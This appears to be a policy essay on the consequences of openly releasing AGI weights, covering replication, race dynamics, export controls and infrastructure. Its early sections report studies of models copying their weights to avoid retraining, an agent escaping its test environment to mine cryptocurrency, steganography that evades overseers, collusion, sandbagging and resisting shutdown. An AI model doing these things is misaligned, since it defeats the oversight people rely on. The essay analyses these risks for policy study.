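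An AGI the size of Kimi K3 would be too big to run on a shelf of TV boxes, but it could pay for a server if it had an income. To keep running, it would have to earn at least $40 an hour, the illustrative price used earlier. An expert's work is often worth more than that, but everybody else could run the same AGI, and competition would push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computers. A copy without an owner might then earn enough to keep running but have little left to pay for more copies. Wide release would therefore make it harder for any one copy to earn much money honestly, though it wouldn't limit copies that committed fraud or used stolen computing power.

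### Improving without help

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Jack Clark's argument that AI systems may soon "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors on their own". If escaped copies could do this, they might become too capable for the defences people had prepared.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested part of the claim. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The test took place in July and covered only two papers, and an AGI would presumably do better. But even a copy with good ideas would need a large data centre to train a successor of its own size.

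A copy could improve more easily by downloading a better open model when somebody publishes one and using it to continue the same task. It could also rewrite the software that lets it use tools, which takes far less computing power than training.

### Whether a copy would try

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate, but models have tried when researchers gave them a reason. Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao in which over half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. They also cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without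 those documents.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a less staged incident, in which an experimental agent built by scientists with links to Alibaba got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says AI agents have already broken out of test environments and broken into other systems, and describes full escape as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

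Air and colleagues expect training to make self-preservation more common. Developers increasingly train agents to finish long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish if it stays running and has plenty of resources. Developers can also train a model to accept being shut down, but after an open release, a single user could train that acceptance away or write "keep yourself running" into the instructions. The absence of spontaneous attempts is therefore more reassuring about a closed AGI than about an open one.

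### Competition and supervision

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. An AGI that has to wait overnight for a manager's approval will lose a sale to one that can agree a price immediately.

How quickly this would matter depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose unsupervised copies do 1% of all AGI work, and supervised copies expand their work by 5% a month. If the unsupervised copies expand by 20% a month, they will do half the work in just under three years. If they expand by 6%, it will take about 40 years, which leaves plenty of time for new laws. In medicine or banking, supervised copies could even have the advantage, because customers and insurers may refuse to deal with an AGI that nobody is checking.

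Competition may also change how the surviving systems behave. Hammond and colleagues warn that it could favour deception and aggression, as evolution may have done in humans. They describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents consistently cooperated at high levels, but results differed between models. So competition doesn't always make agents worse, and the outcome may depend heavily on which model people copy.

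Customers of a closed AGI would also feel pressure to remove supervision, but its developer could require approval for risky actions and cut off customers who disabled the requirement. The developer of an open AGI could only recommend such approval.

### Switching them off

To stop a growing population of copies, people would have to shut down running copies faster than new ones started, but they would not have to find every stored file. If a copy survives for *L* days on average and makes a new copy every *T* days, it makes *L*/*T* copies in total. The population grows if *L*/*T* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

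| Survival (*L*) | Time to make a copy (*T*) | New copies from each | 1,000 copies after ten generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 days | 5 days | 0.8 | about 107 |
| 5 days | 5 days | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 2 | about 1 million |

Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to take days to double, which would give defenders a chance. Servers are more worrying because each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes in experiments by Air and colleagues, who cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Copies spreading at that rate would soon run out of suitable machines, but by then they could have affected most of the valuable ones.

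A copy that paid for its servers would be harder to find than one that broke into them, because the cloud company would see an ordinary customer. Even if all the running copies were shut down, someone could start new ones from a stored file.

### Does open release make this worse?

Concordia AI and Z.ai left loss of control off their list for lack of evidence that openness makes it worse, which is a reasonable summary of the record so far. The best-known incident, the July breach of Hugging Face, involved closed models in an internal test. A developer could lose control of an AGI before deciding whether to publish it, and a misbehaving AGI inside a large laboratory would have access to far more computing power than one on a rented server.

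But nobody has yet released a model that could support itself for long, so such evidence has had little chance to appear. A developer that publishes a model gives up the controls it would use to stop a runaway system. Tse and colleagues address this danger to some extent by adopting "red lines" from an earlier framework, which include loss of control.

An open AGI could download its own weights, while a closed one would have to steal or recreate them before it could run anywhere else. In some runs of the replication experiments, the agents that Air and colleagues tested worked out on their own that the model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it. If an AGI could do the remaining steps of replication, open release would remove one of the main barriers to escape. So the claim that openness makes no difference is fair for most models released so far but probably wrong for an AGI.

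### Would many AGIs check one another?

Zuckerberg and others think AGIs of similar strength would restrain each other. On this view, if one tried to seize a power station, others would notice and stop it, because their owners need electricity too.

Rivalry between powerful systems protects people only if enough of those systems have goals that depend on people being safe, and rivalry doesn't guarantee that they do. Two companies bidding for the same farmland may watch each other closely without protecting the tenants. Hammond and colleagues point out that even if every agent faithfully serves its owner, agents can come into conflict when their owners' interests diverge. Such a conflict could harm everyone else.

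The systems must also gain at least as much by exposing each other as by working together against people. Simple programs already seem able to cooperate at customers' expense. After German petrol stations adopted software that set prices automatically, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues think the programs had learned to collude. The smaller rise across all markets fits the idea that collusion becomes harder with more competitors, which would favour having many AGIs.

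More capable systems could coordinate secretly. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Two identical AGIs might cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could reason that the other will make the same choice.

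Finally, the systems must not all fail together. Suppose each watcher has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous action. If the watchers are independent, the chance that all *k* of them miss it is 0.5*ᵏ*. But suppose they are copies of one model, and 10% of dangerous actions fall into a blind spot that they share:

| Watchers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with the shared blind spot |
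| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 10% |

Beyond about ten watchers, more copies add almost nothing, and a different model without their shared blind spot would help much more. An open release could therefore produce millions of AGIs without producing many independent checks. Five developers with separately built AGIs might provide better checks, although Hammond and colleagues warn that even separate models can share weaknesses because their training data overlap.

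### Altered copies, shared flaws and outside research

Copies are most likely to keep each other in check if the AGI is well aligned at release and only some users alter it. Most copies would still be trustworthy, and those working for banks, hospitals and governments would probably have most of the computing power. They could block an altered copy's payments and repair the systems it attacked, but they would be less help against a pathogen. There could be more altered copies than people who want a dangerous AGI, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

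A flaw that the developer missed would be much worse. Suppose the AGI behaves well in tests but takes money and computing power for itself when it is confident that nobody will notice. Every copy would have this tendency, including the ones guarding against it. Attacks on some shared weaknesses could also spread from agent to agent. Gu and colleagues (described in Hammond and colleagues) showed that one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

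A closed AGI with the same flaw would also have it in every conversation, but its developer could correct every copy at once, provided the AGI hadn't already escaped.

Open release could make such a flaw easier to find, because some alignment research requires access to a model's internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute compared ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. With small models, monitors that read only what the model wrote became less accurate as tasks got harder, while detectors that examined its internal activity worked well throughout. With a larger model on a more complex task, both methods became less accurate, so having the weights does not guarantee that researchers will find the flaw.

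Even if outside researchers found the flaw a month after the release, it might be too late to fix every copy. Careful owners could install a corrected version, but copies running without an owner would have nobody to install it.

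## How would power shift between companies and states?

Publishing an AGI's weights would end its developer's monopoly, but it wouldn't make everyone who downloaded them equally powerful. A government with fifty data centres could do far more with them than a government with one. The release would also change how hard companies and states raced to build the next system. Theorists were studying this problem before large language models existed.

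### What openness does to a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers promptly published all their code, algorithms and scientific findings. He was concerned with how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Bostrom thought openness would shrink the front-runner's lead. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. This makes it hard for the leader to slow down. If a company has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it, it can take that time with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would have to let a rival overtake it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them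 will skip the work. Safety measures that slow the AI itself raise the same problem, because a company can run a safe AI at a hundredth of the speed and stay ahead only if no close rival is running an unsafe one at full speed.

Openness might also leave less time for safety work, because it would speed up AI research in general. Safety researchers already share most of their results, so they would gain less from openness than other researchers. Bostrom considered this effect fairly weak. He also saw a benefit for safety, since developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe their system is than about how well it works, and outsiders could correct them.

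Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that a small group would monopolise advanced AI. But it would also make it harder for the world to coordinate, which could be disastrous if some technology turned out to favour attackers heavily. He concluded that openness was mostly good in the near term, but leaned towards thinking that openness about code and science late in the race would raise the risk of a permanent catastrophe. A developer could start open and close later, but Bostrom pointed out that nobody has much reason to trust a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it.

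Bostrom was writing in 2017 about publishing code and science. Publishing an AGI's weights would close the gap between the leading developer and its rivals faster, since rivals could start using the AGI the same day. They would still have to work out how to build a better one, although the AGI could help them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models part of this problem as a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.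 If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its expected value would then be at most *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It has no reason to take the risk as long as

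*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.5. If an open release cut the lead to 0.1, safety would fall to 0.125, though it would stay at 0.5 if enmity also fell to 0.2. A leader with no lead would take no precautions.

The less obvious result concerns what the teams know. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

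| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | *µ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The larger *µ* is, the more capability matters and the less a team gains by cutting safety. Information usually raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. But when enmity and *µ* are both low, teams are safer knowing each other's capability than knowing only their own, because a team that doesn't much mind losing will give up when it sees that its rival has even a small lead. If enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when two teams know each other's capability, 78%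 when each knows only its own, and 50% when neither knows even its own.

An open release would add teams to the race, bring their capabilities closer together and show each team how good its rivals' starting point was. In this model, each of those changes usually makes a disaster more likely. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust, so a release could also reduce enmity.

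The model is very simple, assuming that one team wins everything and that safety always slows a team down. It also describes a race to build the first AI, which would end once somebody published an AGI. It better fits the race that might follow, to build something well beyond an AGI. Everyone would start that race with the same system, though some would have more computers than others.

### Equal weights, unequal power

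Suppose one country has a million accelerators, another has 10,000, and both download an AGI the size of Kimi K3. If each installation uses 64 accelerators, the minimum Moonshot recommends for a service with many users, the first country can run 15,625 installations and the second 156. The first country then has a hundred times as many copies doing expert work, even though both have the same model.

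The advantage of running more copies of the model depends on the work. If the copies are answering patients' questions, a country with a hundred times as many copies as another can help a hundred times as many patients. In research, the copies would often duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish. If research output grew with the square root of the number of copies, for illustration, that country would do only ten times as much research. For some purposes a few copies are enough, such as finding a flaw in a particular program or planning how to make a pathogen. An open release would therefore narrow the gap in what countries can do at all, including some kinds of attack, much more than the gap in how much they can produce.

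Bostrom expected computing power to be the main remaining advantage once developers shared their algorithms. He thought this would shift influence towards existing governments and elites, who can buy computers, and away from whichever laboratory made a breakthrough. He also thought a single company was less likely to control most computing power than to make a decisive discovery, and described computing power as fairly widely distributed. That description now looks doubtful, given the estimate Hedlin cites that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. If a Chinese company released an AGI openly, American cloud companies could benefit more than most of the countries that welcomed the release.

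Openness could still help small groups by letting them build on published ideas, as Bostrom illustrates in a footnote. Suppose a better system requires three separate insights, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of having each of them within a few years, while a group of ten has a 65% chance of each. If everybody works in secret, the group is about 275 times as likely as the lone researcher to get all three. If other people have published the first two, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the third. Publishing weights would help the lone researcher less than publishing ideas would, and testing an idea on a system the size of a frontier AGI would still require a large computer.

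### Chip controls after a release

US export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. Once an AGI was public, these controls could no longer keep it from anyone, because even a country with very few chips could download it and run some copies.

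A country's supply of chips would still limit how many copies of the AGI it could run and how quickly it could train a successor. An open release would also make chips more valuable, so governments would probably fight harder over them. A country with a tenth as many chips as its rival would need two and a half years to reach the rival's present level if its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as worldwide sales have been growing. By then, the rival's stock would have grown too.

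The controls may also be encouraging Chinese companies to publish their models. In August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that limited access to chips makes it hard for a Chinese startup to serve its users while training the next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for users on their own computers. American policy could therefore be adding to the supply of open models that some American officials want to restrict.

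### Paying for the next model

A developer that gave its AGI away might struggle to pay for a successor. Suppose it spent $10 billion on training, and customers would pay $20 billion a year to use the system. If the developer kept the AGI closed and 60% of that revenue was profit, it would recover its costs in ten months. If it published the weights, competition between hosts might cut the profit margin to 10%. With a quarter of the market, the developer would then make $500 million a year in profit and take 20 years to recover its costs. These invented figures overstate the open developer's profit, because competition would also lower prices and therefore total revenue.

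Bostrom argues that companies sometimes innovate even when anyone may copy the result, because copying takes time and gives the inventor a head start. The head start would be very short for an openly released AGI, because another host could download it in hours. An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that benefits from a new technique because it owns ore that nobody could reach before, even though its competitors may use the technique too. In AI, Alibaba's cloud business and Nvidia's chip business are examples of such assets. For startups without such a business, Webster thinks open releases bring attention as they look for investors and staff.

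These motives have so far been enough to get the strongest open models funded, but they may not be enough for whatever comes after an AGI, which might cost far more. A government could fund it for strategic reasons, and would then probably expect to decide whether to publish it. A developer could also keep the AGI closed long enough to recover its costs, then release it. Meta published Muse Spark Open about six months after launching its closed Muse Spark.

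A free AGI would also reduce what other developers could charge. This might slow the race, because companies would have less money and less reason to train a slightly better system. The effect would be much smaller if customers expected the next system to be good enough to pay for despite the free one, or if states took over the funding.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Two events in the summer of 2026 gave governments practical reasons to care about who controls a model. The first was the US order in June against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

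On 22 June, the Shenzhen trade agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心 listed the ban on foreign use of the two models in its weekly bulletin for local companies, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), along with other trade measures, such as new rules on jam in the Gulf states. Two weeks later, it listed the order's withdrawal. For exporters, access to an AI model had become another foreign supply that a government could cut off at short notice.

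A 19-day interruption is a nuisance for a company that uses AI to write software and can temporarily switch to another model, but it would be much more serious for a country whose hospitals, tax office and power companies all relied on one closed AGI. The American government's order that caused the interruption covered every foreign national, including citizens of its allies, so a country could lose access without having any quarrel with the United States.

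Kimi K3 followed in July. Nobody could withdraw it from people who had the weights, which appealed to foreign users and worried some people in Washington, where officials began to discuss bans and sanctions. A ban would have deprived American companies of a cheap tool that their foreign competitors could still use.

American critics also accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on answers from closed American ones. A developer that does this gets some of the benefit of a rival's research without paying for it, which weakens the rival's reason to invest. Such accusations are hard for outsiders to settle because developers rarely publish their training data, and a model can come to resemble another through training on text from the web. Distillation also can't fully explain a strong model. It requires a better model to copy from, so by itself it helps a company catch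 up but does little to put it ahead.

After an open release, an AGI's developer couldn't stop anyone from distilling it. Closed developers could still block distillation of any better system, and would have more reason to do so, since a better system would then be their only advantage besides computing power.

### Xi Jinping's two demands

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks China's leaders want both openness and control, and haven't decided what to do when the two conflict. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers, who concluded that China had committed itself to open models whatever the risk. Openness was part of the first of Xi's four views on AI, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech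 by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

China's government could have stopped its companies from publishing models. Since it didn't, Webster infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases, because open models put Chinese technology into other countries' software, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and compete with American companies' expensive services.

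Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing stop open releases. Whatever model dissidents use, they have to get past identity checks and surveillance to reach large numbers of people in China, and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop the releases. That seems right for an AGI too. GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking than its predecessor, came out soon after he wrote.

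Chinese officials had been discussing restrictions since June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led private talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 21 July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. Nobody had decided anything by then, but the talks covered unreleased models, which are the only ones a government can still keep from spreading.

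### China's draft export rules

The October draft from China's commerce and science ministries (商务部, 2026) would add AI, biomedical and solar technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that helps find software flaws. The ban would also cover core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

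The ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to each way of supplying a model abroad, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| As a small version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Installed on servers abroad, if it contains restricted technology | Licence needed, with automatic approval in lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud |
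| By open release | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company files |
| Already public | Not covered |

The American order in June cut off foreigners' access to a service. The Chinese draft would leave services alone and supervise the transfer of the technology itself. Foreign users would therefore get Chinese AI most easily as a service, the form that gives them the least independence, because a Chinese company or the government could later switch it off. Neither could easily switch off a model on foreign servers.

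Under the draft, an ordinary commercial AGI could count as restricted technology and still get an automatic licence for open release. But almost any AGI could write malicious code, so officials could argue that it belonged in the prohibited category.

Public comment on the rules closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. But one part, in force since 16 October, requires a company to register the recipient, country, intended use and expected price before exporting a listed technology. This requirement seems designed for a sale to a single customer, since an open release has no particular recipient and no price.

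Companies have still used the registration system for open releases. In late October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval, but *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax registered some upcoming models as well as recent ones. Beijing therefore learns about at least some open releases before they happen, when it could still stop them.

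In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's commerce ministry says it consulted major companies before revising its list of technologies barred or restricted from export, and promises to remove outdated ones. If officials did that for AI, a model too sensitive to export one year could become exportable a year or two later, much as American developers might publish a model once it was no longer their best.

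### Would a release calm the race?

An open AGI might make the race less dangerous by removing the fear of a monopoly, but only if the competitors expected it to be shared while they were still racing. Bostrom similarly argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. A surprise release would come too late to calm the race to AGI, and having this year's AGI wouldn't reassure a government that feared its rival would build something stronger and keep it.

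The release would also give every company with a large data centre an expert research staff and the same starting point. The front-runner would lose its lead, and with it time it might have spent on safety. If open developers would have matched its AGI in four months anyway, it would lose only those four months. If the AGI was speeding up its owner's research so much that the lead was growing, the owner would lose far more time, but the release would also prevent a monopoly that might otherwise have been permanent.

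The release seems more likely to intensify the race than to calm it, at least among the American and Chinese companies with the most computing power. They would still want to be first to the next system, and the release would have removed part of the leader's advantage. Recent events offer weak evidence for this. After a year and a half of strong Chinese open releases, American officials were discussing sanctions and Chinese officials were drafting export controls. The two governments did set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, but AsiaOne presents it as a response to the technology's dangers rather than to open releases.

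This could change if the release came with an agreement among the main governments to limit training of stronger systems. If they could also check each other's data centres, each would have less to fear from losing its lead. Publishing the AGI might make such an agreement easier to sign, because a country that was behind wouldn't be agreeing to stay behind permanently. But publishing it would also let many more people break the agreement in secret, although they would need a lot of chips to get very far.

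### Depending on whoever releases

A country could avoid an American monopoly and still come to depend on the company that published the AGI. Its programmers would build software on the model, its universities would teach people to use it, and its government departments would wait for the next version. The developer could then keep that version closed or offer it only to friendly countries. The ministry's spokesperson has already said that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get easier access to technology exports for joint projects, according to 谢 and 黄. Such influence may be one of the main things a state gains from encouraging open releases.

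The weights can also carry their maker's preferences. Webster notes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built in. Users can train some of it away if they notice it, but they may not notice a slant in how an AGI summarises a border dispute or advises a trade negotiator. A hidden instruction that made the system behave differently for certain users would be even harder to find.

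Even so, this dependence is weaker than dependence on a closed service. If the developer stopped releasing models, or its government ordered it to stop, everyone could keep the last version they had. They would fall behind gradually instead of losing access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June. A country could also switch to another developer's open model, and this would be easier if it had built its software to work with several.

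### Countries with neither models nor chips

Most countries have no frontier developer and very little computing power. Releasing an AGI openly would give them expert-level AI that no foreign company or government could take back, which they could hardly get otherwise. But they would still need computers to run it. If they rented those from American companies, the US government could cut off their access to the cloud service, so they would have little independence in practice.

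A modest reserve of its own AI chips would make a large difference to a country. Ten installations of 64 chips each would cost about $28 million a year at an illustrative rental price of $5 per chip per hour, which many governments could afford. The reserve could keep hospitals, courts and emergency services going during a dispute, though it wouldn't let the country compete with the United States in research or industry. Neighbouring countries could share the cost, but the host could then cut the others off. Renting in two countries that are unlikely to impose sanctions at the same time would be cheaper and might be nearly as good.

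The same countries would be exposed to much of the harm. A state with few security specialists and little capacity to make vaccines would struggle to defend itself against attackers who have an AGI. It could still prefer an open release if the alternative was permanent reliance on Washington or Beijing. A government that considered an engineered pandemic the greater danger could reasonably prefer a closed AGI with guaranteed access. That guarantee would require a contract that the supplier's government couldn't override, and the June order suggests that such a contract would be hard to get.

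These countries currently have almost no say in whether a company publishes an AGI. They could ask for advance notice, early access for their security teams, and help with vaccines and computing power before a release. Their bargaining position would be best before the weights were public, because afterwards the developer could withhold only the next model.

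## Would it become a shared layer like the internet?

People who favour open models often compare them with the internet, or with the software that runs it. Each of these is a shared layer, meaning a common technical base that many parties build on and none of them can withdraw. An openly released AGI could not be withdrawn either, since nobody could delete every copy. It is less certain that many parties would keep building on the same AGI, because an AI model is much easier to replace than the internet.

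### What makes the internet a shared layer

The internet consists of separately owned networks that exchange data under common rules, known as protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) specifies how to address packets of data. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) resends lost packets and puts all the packets in order. Engineers call the pair TCP/IP.

Nobody needs a licence to use these protocols. The 1981 specification of IP is about 50 pages long, and any company can write software that follows it and exchange data with everyone else. Many companies and governments own parts of the network, but none owns all of it.

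The internet also becomes more useful as more people use it, and it would be worthless with only one user. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950, though the value doesn't rise that fast because most of those pairs will never want to communicate.

Finally, IP standardises very little. It works the same way whether a packet travels by cable or radio and whether it contains an email or part of a film. Engineers could therefore replace telephone lines with fibre, and programmers could invent the web and video calls, without changing IP.

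In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls a technology generative if people can use it, without asking permission, to make things its designers never planned. He considers how much work it saves, how many tasks it suits, how easy it is to learn and to get, and how easily people can pass on what they make with it. An open AGI would do well on nearly all of these. It might be easier to learn than the early internet, since people could instruct it in ordinary language, but the cost of chips would make it harder to get.

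Zittrain also warned that generative technology can drive away its own users. Anyone could write programs for a personal computer, including viruses, and he expected frightened users to move to locked-down devices whose makers decide what runs on them. Similarly, if altered copies of an openly released AGI caused enough trouble, many people might prefer a company's filtered service even though the weights were free.

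Brett Frischmann, another legal scholar, offers a broader test in *Infrastructure* (2012). A resource counts as infrastructure if many people can use it at once, they want it mainly for what they can produce with it, and they can produce a wide range of things, including some of public value. Roads and the internet pass this test, and an AGI mostly would too. Any number of people can copy the weights, but they need chips to run them, and chips, like roads, can get congested. However, a resource can pass the test and still be fairly easy to replace. The history of TCP/IP shows what makes replacement hard.

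### Why IPv4 is still here

TCP/IP replaced an earlier protocol, NCP, on the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew. The network then had only a few hundred computers and one sponsor. The US Defense Department made TCP/IP its official standard in March 1982, and any computer that hadn't switched by 1 January 1983 would lose access (Internet Society, 2016). Under the plan in *RFC 801* (RFC Editor), most computers would run both protocols for a while, and relay machines would pass traffic between those that ran only one. The switch may have overrun even with a deadline and a single authority. Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, asked other historians of the internet whether it had really lasted until mid-1983, as the progress reports seemed to indicate.

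Nobody could give such an order today. IPv4, the version of IP from that period, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people alive. In 1998, according to Tom's Hardware, engineers designed a replacement, IPv6, which has a practically unlimited supply of addresses. But Ford reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed 50% only on 28 March 2026. The figure was 73% in France, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt, and an average of several worldwide measurements was only 43%.

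*Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, explains why this took so long. Companies had already spent heavily on IPv4 equipment and wanted to get their money's worth. The two versions can't communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4 as well or translate between the two. Engineers had also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which eased the shortage. Companies without much old equipment, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, moved faster.

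A simplified calculation shows why so many networks wait. Suppose switching costs a network 3 and will be worth 10 once every other network has switched. If the benefit is proportional to *s*, the share of other networks that have already switched, then switching is worthwhile only when

10*s* > 3

Nobody gains by switching until 30% of the others have. The Defense Department solved this problem in 1983 by making everyone switch at the same time. But a company that replaces its AI model with a better one gets the whole benefit of 10 immediately, whatever model anyone else uses.

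### Comparing an AGI with the internet

| | The internet | An open AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people have in common | A published standard | A file of weights |
| Who can make their own version | Anyone who follows the standard | Anyone can alter a copy, but few can train an equivalent |
| Value of other users | Essential | None directly, though they may create useful tools |
| Control | No single owner | Nobody controls the copies, but a developer decides whether to publish the next version |
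| Replacing it | Many others have to change too | One user can change alone |
| Improving it | Each network can upgrade its own equipment | Somebody has to pay for more training |

If every copy of one company's internet software vanished, another company could write a replacement from the specification, and it would work with everything else. Nobody can write an AGI from a specification, so a developer would have to train a new one. It might have similar abilities, but it would behave differently in many small ways, and software that relied on the old behaviour might fail.

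A weights file is also fixed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that a model contains only what was in its training data when training ended, so somebody has to supply it with later prices, laws and changes to programs. An AGI's users could keep it useful for years by improving the search tools and databases around it, but those tools wouldn't correct its reasoning.

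### How easily people switch

Open models have replaced one another quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Meta's models were the base for 44% of new fine-tuned versions in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. The share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Meta's decline was even steeper on OpenRouter, where its share of open-model use fell from 37.4% to zero in the year to January 2026. The true share was probably above zero, since the data covered only the ten most popular open models each month, but developers had clearly switched to other models.

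People often use several models, which makes it easier to switch between them. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of a good new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks, while popular apps used a mixture of models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that 82.4% used at least two AI assistants, although the respondents were probably more interested in technology than most people.

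Businesses also switch models when the savings are large enough. Taboga mentions that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, although their total use grew nearly fortyfold because the market expanded so quickly.

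Still, a customer who switches models may have a lot to rebuild, including, according to Taboga, conversation histories, connections to other software, security permissions, and prompts and tests that staff have tuned to one model. Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mainly replaced use of the previous Sonnet, with no obvious effect on rival models. Switching is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, but a hospital that had spent two years testing an AGI on its own patients would be much slower to change.

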